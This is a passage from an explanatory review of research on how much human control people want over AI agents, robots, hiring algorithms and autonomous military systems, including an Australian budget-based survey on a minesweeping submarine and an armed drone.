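To find out what agents could do, Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level for 47.5%, and experts did for the remaining quarter or so. The two groups often disagreed widely where experts saw little need for a human. Financial examiners mostly chose H4 for their tasks and the experts H1. Travel agents, medical transcriptionists and bookkeepers mostly chose H2, and the experts H1. Aerospace engineers, however,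 mostly chose H3 and the experts H5.

The experts' ratings are a weak standard of comparison, though, because the experts agreed with each other only moderately and were judging the agents of early 2025. The ratings also measure technical feasibility, so a worker can reasonably want to keep a task that an agent could do.

Workers disagreed widely about how much automation they wanted. After Shao and colleagues controlled for workers' background and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in desired automation, and differences between people rating the same task accounted for the rest. The design makes it hard to judge whether the task really matters so little, because each task received at most about eight ratings on average and the model did not separate a worker's general tendency to give high or low ratings from random noise. The figure was 40.5%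 for 238 tasks that the researchers selected because workers agreed about them and their average ratings were unusually high or low, but selecting tasks this way almost guarantees a larger figure.

Occupations differ in the people they attract as well as in their tasks. Editors may want to keep editing because the task requires a human, or because people who love editing become editors.

Workers and customers can also view the same task differently. Ticket agents gave tracing lost baggage an average of 1.50 out of 5, the joint lowest score in the audit. Tracking lost baggage was also one of the five travel scenarios in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, and travel was the domain their respondents most wanted to automate. Without a separate score for that scenario, the comparison is only suggestive. A passenger might well be glad to leave the phone calls to an AI agent, while helping that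 passenger may be one of the better parts of a ticket agent's job.

Workers' stated desire for automation also matches poorly with what people already use AI for. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage of the chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25.

### Four ways to control a household robot

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people at an American university to compare four versions of the same household robot. The first was fully autonomous and could start chores without a command. The second learned from the user's demonstrations, and the user could take over with a controller. A professional operator from outside the household controlled the third remotely, and the user controlled the fourth.

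Participants first rated how much in control each robot would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the researchers' model, the estimated ratings were 3.4 for the robot that the user drives, 2.5 for the one that the user teaches, 1.5 for the autonomous robot and about 1.4 for the one that an operator drives. The last two did not differ significantly. Participants did not expect to feel more in control with the operator's robot than with the autonomous one, even though the operator is fully in the loop and the robot does nothing unless he moves it.

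Participants then ranked the four robots for household tasks. Yang and colleagues analysed six of the tasks and dropped two that had confused people.

| Tasks | Risk | Most often ranked first | Other rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watering plants, fetching the mail | Low | The autonomous robot or the one the user teaches | The robots that the user or the operator drives were most often last |
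| Playing a board game with an ill mother, feeding the dog | Medium | The robot the user drives | Opinion was split on second place |
| Making a snack for a child with allergies, fetching medication | High | The robot the user drives | The autonomous robot came last |

Risk explains much of the variation in these preferences. The user-driven robot was near the bottom of participants' preferences for tasks involving plants and mail, but at the top for those involving allergies and medication. The pattern was reversed for the autonomous robot. Participants generally wanted to be more involved when a task was riskier and when the helper was a robot rather than a person.

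The wish to feel in control explains the results for the board game and the dog less well. Only 43% of participants ranked the robot they had taught above the operator's, so a small majority preferred to have a stranger at the controls. If participants had cared only about feeling in control, a large majority should have preferred the robot they had taught. One participant compared the operator to a pet sitter. Another thought the mother would feel less lonely if a person was directing the robot, even if that person wasn't her child. Safety is an unlikely reason for wanting a human in the board game, because a bad move harms nobody. The game is company for the mother, and a robot playing by itself might not provide any.

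### One's own control and a stranger's

Participants did not value the operator for every task. For plants and mail, over a third raised concerns about security or trust, for example that a stranger would see their packages and perhaps their address. Some also ranked the operator low because they didn't want to waste a professional's time on trivial chores. Another person's presence was thus a drawback when the robot fetched the mail but a benefit when it kept the mother company. This resembles a reversed reason, although the published quotations don't show whether any one participant argued both ways.

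The choice between the operator and the taught robot depended much on trust. All the participants who said they distrusted outsiders, about a fifth of the group, preferred the robot they had taught for both the game and the dog. One explained that it would represent her better because it had learned from her directly. People can therefore want influence over a machine without wanting to steer it, or want another person to steer it. A survey option worded only as "a human decides" covers both wishes. A person's own control is also not always the safest choice, and some participants ranked the robot they would drive lower because they doubted that they could handle it.

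The study is too small to show how common these views are. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were under 35, and none of them tried out the four robots. It is better evidence that such reasons exist, and interviews in another setting had similar findings. For *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, Retzer and Niessen (2026) interviewed 20 German-speaking workers in hospitality, manufacturing and care, none of whom had relevant experience of working with robots. Of the three groups, care workers wanted robots to have the least autonomy. In manufacturing and care, most would let a robot carry out a task alone once a human had decided on it, much like the users who wanted to approve an appointment but not to arrange it.

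Retzer and Niessen conclude that workers want humans to remain responsible for emotional tasks. However, one hospitality worker hoped for a robot that would notice when a colleague was sad and cheer them up with a kind word.

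## Experiments that change one feature of the situation

In the household-robot study, participants tended to want to drive the robot themselves when it made a snack for a child with allergies, but not when it fetched the mail. Risk may explain this, but the chores also differ in other ways. For instance, only the snack involves a child, and fetching the mail might let a stranger see the packages. A researcher could isolate the effect of risk by describing the same snack to everyone and mentioning the allergy only to a randomly chosen half.

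Random assignment makes the two halves similar, apart from chance differences, in age, enthusiasm for AI and every other trait, measured or not. If the half who read about the allergy want more control, the allergy is probably the reason. A survey that compares different uses can't support that conclusion, even with thousands of respondents, because the uses differ in several ways at once, as evacuation routes and attack suggestions did in the nine-country survey.

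### The same feature in two domains

An experiment with a single scenario shows only that a feature matters in that scenario. To learn whether it matters in the same way elsewhere, researchers have to change it in at least two domains. The usual model is

y = b0 + b1·D + b2·F + b3·D·F

Here y is how much human control someone wants, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. D is the domain, for example 0 for medicine and 1 for air defence, and F is the feature, for example 0 for low stakes and 1 for high stakes. Then b0 is the average control people want in low-stakes medicine, and b1 is how much more they want in low-stakes air defence. The effect of high stakes is b2 in medicine and b2 + b3 in air defence, so b3, the *interaction*, is the difference between the two effects. The numbers below are invented.

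| | Medicine, low stakes | Medicine, high stakes | Air defence, low stakes | Air defence, high stakes | b2 | b3 | b2 + b3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker effect | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Reversed effect | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | +3 | −5 | −2 |

In both rows, people want more control of medical systems when the stakes are high. In the first row, high stakes also make them want more control of air defence, but the increase is smaller. In the second row, high stakes make them want less control of air defence, perhaps because they think an officer couldn't approve each shot in time. The interaction, b3, is negative in both rows, so a significant b3 isn't enough to establish a reversal. A reversal also requires b2 and b2 + b3 to have opposite signs and each to differ reliably from zero.

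A weaker effect can also be an artefact of the scale. If people gave low-stakes air defence a 9 out of 10, their answers could rise by only one point, even if stakes mattered to them as much as in medicine. Analysing the same answers as percentages or as odds can also create or remove an interaction. A reversal is less likely to be an artefact, because stretching a scale doesn't turn a rise into a fall.

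Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of stakes of the same size, because with four groups of equal size, the standard error of b3 is twice that of the average effect across the two domains. The average can also be small because stakes have opposite effects in the two domains. In the second row, +3 and −2 average to +0.5, which a small study might well report as no effect.

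Even a clear interaction with domain doesn't show which feature of the domain matters, because medicine and air defence differ in many ways. If an effect reverses between two domains, ratings alone can't show whether people's reasons also reversed between them.

### Objective and subjective tasks

In many experiments, the feature that changes is whether participants get a human or a machine. The experimenters compare the two groups' reactions, but they don't measure how much control people want.

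*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, the researchers ran ads for financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of people clicked on the ad for human advice and 0.5% on the ad for the algorithm. For finance, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which Castelo and colleagues treat as equal. Replacing the human with an algorithm therefore lowered the click rate by 1.6 percentage points for dating and by at most 0.2 for finance. The effect depended strongly on the type of advice, but the algorithm did not get more clicks for either type.

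The researchers think the difference arises because people see dating as subjective and finance as a matter of measurable facts. The ads alone can't establish this, because dating is also more intimate than finance. In another experiment, the researchers kept the task the same and changed only its description. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Average reliance was 0.41 among those who read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and 0.22 among those who read that feelings and intuition drive prices. When participants had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the gap nearly disappeared, with averages of 0.40 and 0.36 respectively.

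So how people think of a task matters as well as the task itself. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the same research, also reports that more people clicked on an ad for algorithmic dating advice when the ad claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose a partner.

In 2018, Min Kyung Lee drew a related distinction between tasks that need mechanical skills and tasks that need human ones. She told participants that either a manager or an algorithm had made one of four decisions about employees. They thought the algorithm was about as fair and trustworthy as the manager in the mechanical tasks, which were assigning work and setting schedules, but less so when it hired people or evaluated their performance.

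Other research from the same period found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019, *Algorithm appreciation*).

### Newer meta-analyses

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues tried to reconcile the results in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*. It combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. According to MIT Sloan, they had coders rate each context on AI's perceived capability and the perceived need for personalization.

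On average, the studies fit this proposal. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In other contexts, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples of the first group, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses as examples of the second.

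The meta-analysis supports only part of the explanation by Castelo and colleagues. For its supplementary analyses, 13 coders also rated how much each decision involves logical reasoning and how much it involves emotions. Emotion made hardly any difference after accounting for the AI's capability. Where coders thought AI capable, the average preference for it was 0.18 in emotional contexts and 0.07 in unemotional ones, neither significantly different from zero. Where they thought it less capable, people preferred humans by 0.50 and 0.53 respectively. This suggests that people avoid algorithms for emotional tasks because they expect the algorithms to do badly, as Castelo and colleagues also believed, but it gives little reason to think that emotion matters apart from that.

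Still, the coders' ratings were not randomly assigned. The original experimenters randomised whether participants faced a human or a machine, but not how capable AI was at a task such as cancer diagnosis or sales forecasting. In this respect the meta-analysis resembles a very large survey of different uses. Results also vary widely within the groups of contexts. When contexts are divided at the median ratings, the 80% prediction interval for the group most favourable to AI runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new experiment in that group could easily find a preference for humans.

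Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average effect of 0.21 in favour of humans. They argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, changes fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Consistent with this argument, they did not systematically favour the human answers. However, participants did not have to act on the answers they rated, so they might still object to an algorithm that decided for them.

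### Moral content, stakes and public authorities

Bigman and Gray ran nine studies for *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In the first six, participants objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. This objection was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and it persisted in two studies where the machine's decision turned out well. In the last three studies, Bigman and Gray tried to make such machines more acceptable, for example by having them only give advice. Some of these changes showed promise, but they concluded that the aversion is hard to eliminate.

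This is good evidence that the aversion extends across several domains, but weaker evidence that moral content causes it. To test that, researchers have to compare decisions that have moral implications with similar ones that don't. Investment offers such a comparison. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a later experiment on responsibility, reviews a study by Niszczota and Kaszás in which people especially preferred human agents for financial decisions with moral implications.

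Moral content does not always make people less accepting of machines, though. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes experiments by Bertram Malle and others in which someone could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human. They also blamed humans much more for acting than for not acting, but blamed robots almost equally for either. Another group of researchers found no such difference between robots and humans. These results concern which choice a machine should make, and someone could expect a robot to save the four but still want a person in charge of it.

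High stakes also seem to make people more reluctant to use machines, but there is less evidence for this. In the laboratory experiment in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (2024), participants were less willing to use an algorithm when they risked a loss, even though it demonstrably outperformed a human expert. Losses in a laboratory are small, and the experiment does not show whether the risk of a more serious loss in medicine or defence would have the same effect.

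Georg Wenzelburger and colleagues surveyed 2,661 Germans about two real public-sector applications, one that predicts crime for the police and one that predicts skin cancer. Acceptance depended much less on how well the algorithm performed than on whether respondents trusted the organisation using it and thought the problem important. Trust and importance were respondents' own views, so the researchers couldn't assign them at random. Both applications were public, so the study couldn't test what difference a public setting makes. The Danish survey, which also covered companies, found no consistent difference between public bodies and companies.

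### Opposition to weapons that make fewer mistakes

In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published experiments on whether Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the threat. Participants were more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) report in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that opposition weakened substantially when the weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives.

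Rosendorf and colleagues then tested three common objections to these weapons: that they make mistakes, that nobody can be held responsible for them, and that they violate human dignity. In June 2022, they asked 999 US adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He can use a drone whose human pilot chooses the target, or one whose computer program chooses it without further human input. Participants read different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then said which drone he should use.

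| Information about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| The piloted drone is modestly riskier | About 60% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 65% |

The 7% is the published figure, and the other shares are calculated from it and the published odds ratios. A modest advantage in accuracy persuaded most people. A larger advantage persuaded hardly anyone else, and the difference between the last two groups is not significant. Participants apparently cared much more about which drone was safer than about how much safer it was.

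Roughly 35–40% of people still preferred the human pilot when the machine was less likely to kill civilians. They may not all object to autonomy on principle. Some may not have believed the figures, and anyone who first answered "neither" then had to pick one of the drones.

Without information about risk, people seem to assume that the autonomous drone is more likely to misidentify a target. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put that risk at about 55%, compared with about 37% for the piloted drone. But mistaken assumptions about accuracy can't fully explain the aversion, because even people who thought the risks were equal mostly chose the piloted drone.

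To test whether concern about responsibility affected support, Rosendorf and colleagues told a fifth group that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. In another survey, most respondents thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable (57%) or morally responsible (55%) for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. A sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone. But responsibility may also have mattered little to most people, since only 8 of 216 in the group with no information on risk mentioned it when they explained their choice.

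The evidence on dignity is only correlational. A month later, 836 of the participants answered questions such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those who scored higher on concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The association was no longer significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer, and it did not hold when the researchers weighted the sample to match the US population. In the other survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, although 41% thought it less ethical to be killed by a computer program. Some people do object to machines that kill, but their objection may not be about dignity.

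### Human control for its own sake

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tries to separate two motives for wanting a human involved, which lead to different designs. People may expect the human to catch mistakes, a reason that would disappear if the machine were accurate enough. They may also think that a person ought to judge them, however good the machine is.

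In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between options whose features vary at random and independently of one another. In one such experiment, 1,919 US job seekers each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair that they would prefer to be evaluated by. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human who decided. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. It might also offer an explanation, a human assessment from the start, a human review after a rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

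If people value these safeguards only because they correct mistakes, the safeguards should become more attractive as mistakes become more common. The last column below shows how much each safeguard's value changed when wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%.

| Feature of the hiring system | Effect on the chance that people choose it (percentage points) | Change in that effect as errors rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
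| A human makes the decision | +27.2 | −4.6 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human assessment from the start | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |

The right to a review is the clearest test because its obvious purpose is to overturn wrongful rejections. Yet people valued it almost exactly as much when the system rarely erred as when it often did. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat changes of up to 5 points as negligible, and they could rule out larger changes for the review, the assessment from the start and the audit.

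The result for human decision-making itself is inconclusive. Human decision-making had an advantage over AI alone of 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest. The decline is significant when the researchers analyse percentages but not when they analyse odds, which is the problem of scale described above. The result does not support the idea that people want a human more when the system errs more. Respondents who could choose how to involve a human slightly preferred one who received suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. This preference did not grow with the error rate, although only the first human could accept someone the AI would have rejected.

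The wording of the descriptions strengthens the case that people want more than accuracy. Each description gave one error rate for the whole system, so a system with a human and one without were equally accurate, taken literally, if both wrongly rejected 20% of qualified applicants. People still strongly preferred the one with the human. However, some may not have taken the figure literally and may have assumed that a human would notice something the error rate didn't reflect.

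The value of a review may also have stayed steady because people doubt that reviews work well in a company that makes many mistakes, which would offset their greater need for one. The description said only that a review was available, and it required no time or effort from applicants. All the systems made errors, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would want a review of a system that made none.

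Earlier work gives some support to both motives. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the changes allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much. They also cite a 2022 study in which people valued being able to understand an AI's decisions however accurate it was, but rated this as less important when the AI was more accurate.

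Job seekers would trade human involvement for accuracy. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance of choosing a system by 28.5 percentage points, about as much as having a human decide. These estimates imply that respondents would split roughly evenly between a fully automated system with a 10% wrongful rejection rate and an otherwise identical system with a human decision-maker and a 30% rate. The sample was not representative of all job seekers, and the choices were hypothetical, so the exact trade-off would probably differ in real job applications.

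### Looking for a reversal

The drone and hiring experiments each covered only one domain, so they can't show whether accuracy or a right to review would have the opposite effect in another. The experiments on ads for dating and financial advice, Lee's four management decisions, and Bigman and Gray's moral decisions covered several kinds of task or domain. In all of them, replacing a human with a machine made people either more reluctant or no more willing, so none found a reversal.

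The 2025 meta-analysis found that replacing the human with AI made people more favourable in one group of contexts and less favourable in the other. But this shows only that people prefer machines for some tasks and humans for others. Someone who wants software to detect fraud and a person to conduct therapy may be applying the same consideration in the same way to both tasks, because she wants whichever does the job better.

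The supplement gives hypothetical numbers to show how a preference can change sign without an interaction. Suppose people prefer AI by 0.2 when it is capable and the task is impersonal, but prefer humans by 0.2 when only one of these conditions holds and by 0.6 when neither does. A need for personal treatment then lowers acceptance of AI by 0.4 whether or not the AI is capable, so the two factors do not interact.

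The actual averages, however, show the opposite signs that a reversal requires. When Qin and colleagues divide the contexts at the median ratings, a need for personal treatment goes with a 0.56 lower preference for AI where coders thought AI capable, but a 0.30 higher preference where they thought it less capable. But the confidence intervals for the two groups of contexts where coders thought AI less capable overlap, and the corresponding difference is only 0.11 in another version of the analysis, which groups the contexts differently and leaves out eight outliers. The comparison also involves different tasks in different studies. An experimenter could test for a reversal properly by describing the same diagnosis or forecast to everyone and randomly varying both the AI's skill and the need for personal treatment.

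## The Australian study of a minesweeping submarine and an armed drone

An Australian study collected written reasons as well as choices, which matters because ratings alone can't reveal a reversed reason. In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (2024), Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues had 1,980 Australians design an autonomous submarine that clears mines and an autonomous drone that drops bombs, in a survey that ran from 13 March to 22 May 2023. Participants had a limited budget for each system, so choosing human control could mean giving up something else, such as better sensors.

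### Choosing within a budget

The study used *participatory value evaluation* (PVE), a survey method in which people choose among costed options within a fixed budget and explain their choices in writing. Niek Mouter and other Dutch researchers developed it to measure how much society values different government policies. About 30,000 Dutch people used it to advise their government on relaxing COVID-19 lockdowns. A PVE has four steps:

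1. Participants see the options that a decision-maker is considering.
2. They read what each option would do and what it would cost.
3. They choose a combination that stays within the budget.
4. They explain their choices in writing.

The budget is meant to reduce *hypothetical bias*, the tendency to overstate how much something matters when you don't have to give anything up for it. In a PVE, money spent on a human operator can't also buy a sonar sensor. Hypothetical bias probably affected the Danish survey of eight everyday decisions.

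*How to build a campfire?* (2026) reports a PVE on heating policy in which the same people answered with and without constraints. They first divided 45 points among nine statements according to importance, then set sliders that had consequences. People who had given the most points to low costs for users generally chose individual solutions, even though these cost more. Their top priority without constraints was therefore a poor guide to their choices. The Australian participants did the design tasks only with a budget, so we can't tell from their answers how much the budget affected their choices.

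A budget also makes the results depend on prices. Someone who leaves out human control may not want it, or may want it but find it too expensive.

### How experts drew up the options

The options came from a process based on *value-sensitive design*, a method that identifies the values of those affected and turns them into technical requirements. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) describe this process in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*. The researchers invited 18 people from industry, academia and non-governmental organisations to an interview, and seven accepted. They then invited 46 people to a two-hour online session, and 17 came, including engineers, lawyers and ethicists. Everyone typed under the name of a fruit or an animal, so that rank and personality would matter less.

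The 17 participants listed threats to Australia, such as climate change and armed conflict, and proposed autonomous systems that could help against them. They named 51 values and worked out what some of these would require of three systems: a vessel that clears mines, a drone that drops bombs and a drone that plants trees. Their requirements depended on context. They wanted a human in the loop for both military systems but didn't mention one for the tree-planting drone, which was the only system that raised privacy concerns. One session with 17 people is weak evidence of a general pattern, as the researchers acknowledge.

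The researchers kept the two military systems for the survey, partly because one is defensive and the other offensive. They wrote some of the design options themselves and asked experts whether the costs were realistic. They left out members of the Australian Defence Force and people abroad, because including them would have complicated ethics approval. As a result, soldiers who might work alongside such a drone and foreign civilians who might live where it flies had no part in choosing its features.

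The Australian government funded the research through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. UNSW Canberra (2023), the lead author's university, says the project should help Defence design, develop and use autonomous systems ethically. It also says she has served as a reserve soldier in the Netherlands since 2000. Nothing suggests that the funder influenced the results, but the tasks fit its interests, since participants could improve the two systems but could not reject them. At least one participant suspected the opposite bias and accused the researchers of trying to prove that people don't want autonomous drones.

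### Answers to a direct question

Before the design tasks, participants gave their views on autonomous systems for Australia's defence. Of these participants, 54% supported developing technologies that can detect and strike a target, 25% supported it only if the technologies are better at this than humans, 8% did not support it even then, and 13% didn't know.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add the 25% and the 8% together and report that a third of participants were opposed. This accurately summarizes current support, but only 8% would reject these systems no matter how well they worked. In the American drone experiment, a larger minority insisted on a human pilot even when the machine was safer. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can support developing a technology and still prefer a human pilot for a particular strike.

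### What people added to the submarine

The standard submarine detonates a mine by itself if it has identified it with 99% certainty. Participants could improve the submarine with four sliders, each with four positions, for human control, sonar sensors, batteries, and parts from Australia and its allies. The budget covered at most about a quarter of everything on offer, and participants could not submit a design that exceeded it. A cost meter turned from green to orange to red as they spent.

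| Position of the human control slider | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| The submarine stays fully autonomous | 31% |
| It needs permission when it is less than 99% certain | 61% |
| It always needs permission | 6% |
| It always needs permission, and a human monitors it every hour | 1% |

Participants left the human control slider at its lowest position more often than any other slider. By comparison, 22% added no sensors and 24% added no Australian or allied parts. The difference was larger at the upper end, where only 7% chose one of the top two positions for human control, compared with 22% for sensors and 25% for parts.

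Most people therefore wanted some human control, but very little. How little depends on what the standard submarine does when its confidence about an object is below 99%, which is unclear from the article. If it would detonate the object anyway, the second position puts a human in charge of the riskiest decisions. If it would leave the object alone, the second position takes no decision away from the submarine and only lets a human approve extra detonations. In both cases, the safeguard fails if the submarine misidentifies an object with at least 99% confidence.

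### What people added to the drone

The standard drone finds and strikes targets by itself and has hit the intended target in 98% of cases. This time, participants either chose a feature or left it out, instead of using sliders.

| Feature of the drone | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
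| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode, in which several drones work together | 10% |

These shares add up to 193%, so the average participant chose about two of the seven features. If people had chosen at random, about 28% of them would have chosen each feature, the same share that chose human-assisted decision making. People probably didn't choose at random, and the features had different costs, but on this measure human control was not especially popular.

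However, the 28% who chose human-assisted decisions chose only one form of human control. Geographical restriction and video recordings, which allow later review, are two others. The published figures imply that between 53% and 82% of participants chose at least one of the three. Many participants who did not choose human-assisted decisions may therefore have wanted people to control the drone in another way.

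The 98% figure also lacks a comparison with how often a human hits the intended target. A quarter of the participants needed that comparison, because they had said they would support only systems that outperform humans.

### Finding groups with similar designs

Averages can't show which choices go together. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues therefore used *latent class cluster analysis*, which assumes that the population consists of a few groups and that each group has its own typical pattern of choices. Nobody observes which group a person belongs to. The model infers it from the choices, using

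P(y) = π1·P(y | 1) + π2·P(y | 2) + … + πK·P(y | K)

P(y | k) = P(y1 | k) × P(y2 | k) × … × P(yJ | k)

Here y is one person's choices, y1 to yJ, and K is the number of clusters. The size of cluster k is πk, and P(yj | k) is the probability that a member of cluster k makes choice yj. A computer searches for the sizes and probabilities that make the observed choices most likely. In the full model, a person's background and opinions also affect their chance of belonging to each cluster.

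Suppose someone chose only video recordings and emergency communication for the drone. The probability of this exact combination is about 0.029 in the largest cluster, which has 58% of participants, and about 0.161 in the middle cluster, which has 23%. It is zero in the smallest cluster because nobody there chose emergency communication. Multiplying each probability by the cluster's share of participants gives 0.017 for the largest cluster and 0.037 for the middle one. Based on these choices alone, the person has about a 69% chance of belonging to the middle cluster and a 31% chance of belonging to the largest.

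More clusters always fit the data at least as well, so the researchers needed a rule for when to stop. They used the *Bayesian information criterion*,

BIC = −2·LL + m·ln(N)

where LL is the logarithm of the likelihood, m is the number of parameters and N is the number of people. Lower is better. For the submarine, going from four clusters to five reduces −2·LL by 229. But it adds 39 parameters, and with the 1,925 people implied by the published figures each one costs ln(1,925), or about 7.56. The penalty therefore rises by 295 and the BIC gets worse by 66. The BIC was lowest with four clusters for the submarine and three for the drone.

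The second formula assumes that, within a cluster, people's choices of different features are independent of each other. This fits the study badly because all the features come out of one budget, so buying a battery leaves less for anything else. The model may therefore have sorted people partly by which combinations of features fit the budget. The clusters are a useful summary of common designs, but they may not be distinct groups of people.

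### Four groups for the submarine and three for the drone

The submarine scores in the table range from 0 (everyone in the cluster left the slider at the lowest position) to 100 (everyone moved it to the highest).

| | A little of everything | Batteries first | Human control first | Almost nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of participants | 69% | 15% | 8% | 9% |
| Human control | 27 | 8 | 71 | 2 |
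| Batteries | 30 | 69 | 16 | 1 |
| Sensors | 40 | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Australian and allied parts | 43 | 28 | 18 | 1 |
| Support autonomous systems when asked directly | 55% | 65% | 33% | 44% |

A score of 33 means one step on the slider, and 67 means two. The typical member of the largest cluster therefore moved every slider by about one step. The 8% who put human control first mostly wanted the submarine to ask permission every time.

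The 9% who added almost nothing make the headline figures less reliable. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that these people had trouble with the sliders, didn't want any of the options or weren't taking the survey seriously. Nearly all of them are among the 31% who chose to leave the submarine fully autonomous. Without them, that figure would be about 25%.

The drone clusters divide mainly over human-assisted decisions and emergency communication.

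| | No human assistance | Emergency communication | Human assistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of participants | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 0% | 42% | 99% |
| Emergency communication system | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| Video recordings | 42% | 34% | 38% |
| Extra battery power | 45% | 0% | 29% |
| Geographical restriction | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 25% | 0% | 18% |
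| Swarm mode | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Support autonomous systems when asked directly | 59% | 49% | 46% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue that the people who insisted on human assistance distrust technical fixes, because their next most common choice was video recordings, which need people to watch them. But the group that went without human assistance chose recordings slightly more often. The two groups differed more over batteries, perhaps partly because one had already spent money on human assistance.

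Participants' general opinions of autonomous systems were a poor guide to the designs they chose. In the cluster where nearly everyone wanted human assistance, more people supported autonomous systems (46%) than did not (42%). About half of the participants who said they did not support such systems were in the cluster where nobody added human assistance to the drone. Some of them may have seen no point in improving a weapon they didn't want, and others may have preferred a recording or a boundary to human assistance. Age, gender, education and region did not significantly predict people's cluster in either task, but their opinion of autonomous systems did, as did whether they would support a son or daughter joining the military.

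### Reasons in participants' own words

Two researchers independently read the explanations from the first 300 participants and listed the values and concerns they found. They then used their combined list to code the explanations from 700 participants, about a third of the sample. The article reports which themes were frequent but gives no counts.

Participants cited the operating context as a reason for more human control of the drone and less of the submarine. One wrote that because the drone carries bombs "over areas where people live, you must have a human in the loop". Another saw "Not a great risk to people given the context" because the submarine works deep underwater. These two participants could well agree, since both link control to the danger to humans.

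The article doesn't say whether the same person made both arguments, or how many people did. If some people cited context to justify controlling the drone and others cited it to justify freeing the submarine, then perhaps no individual used the same consideration in both directions, even though the group did.

Some participants may also have given no written reasons. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes an earlier PVE on energy policy in a Dutch municipality, in which only 876 of 1,376 participants explained any of their choices. If the Australian response was similar, the quotations overrepresent people with time or strong opinions.

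Reliability was another common theme. Many who left the submarine autonomous did so on condition that it worked well. One wrote, "I had better sensitivity and reliability, so it doesn't need personal input". Such people saw sensors as a substitute for an operator. Those who added one or two steps of human control trusted the machine only partly and wanted someone to correct its errors or guard against hackers. The few who chose the most human control often wrote in absolute terms, and some feared that machines would take over the world.

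Participants also considered the Australian context, mentioning the country's isolation, dependence on foreign supplies and poor phone coverage. Some of their explanations suggest that they had a different machine in mind from the one in the task. One participant chose emergency communication for the drone because the internet and phones had mostly failed during bushfires where they live, and another chose swarm mode so that drones could help in natural disasters. Emergency communication was the second most popular feature, at 39%, but many of the people who chose it may not have been thinking about a bombing mission.

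### The purpose of a recording

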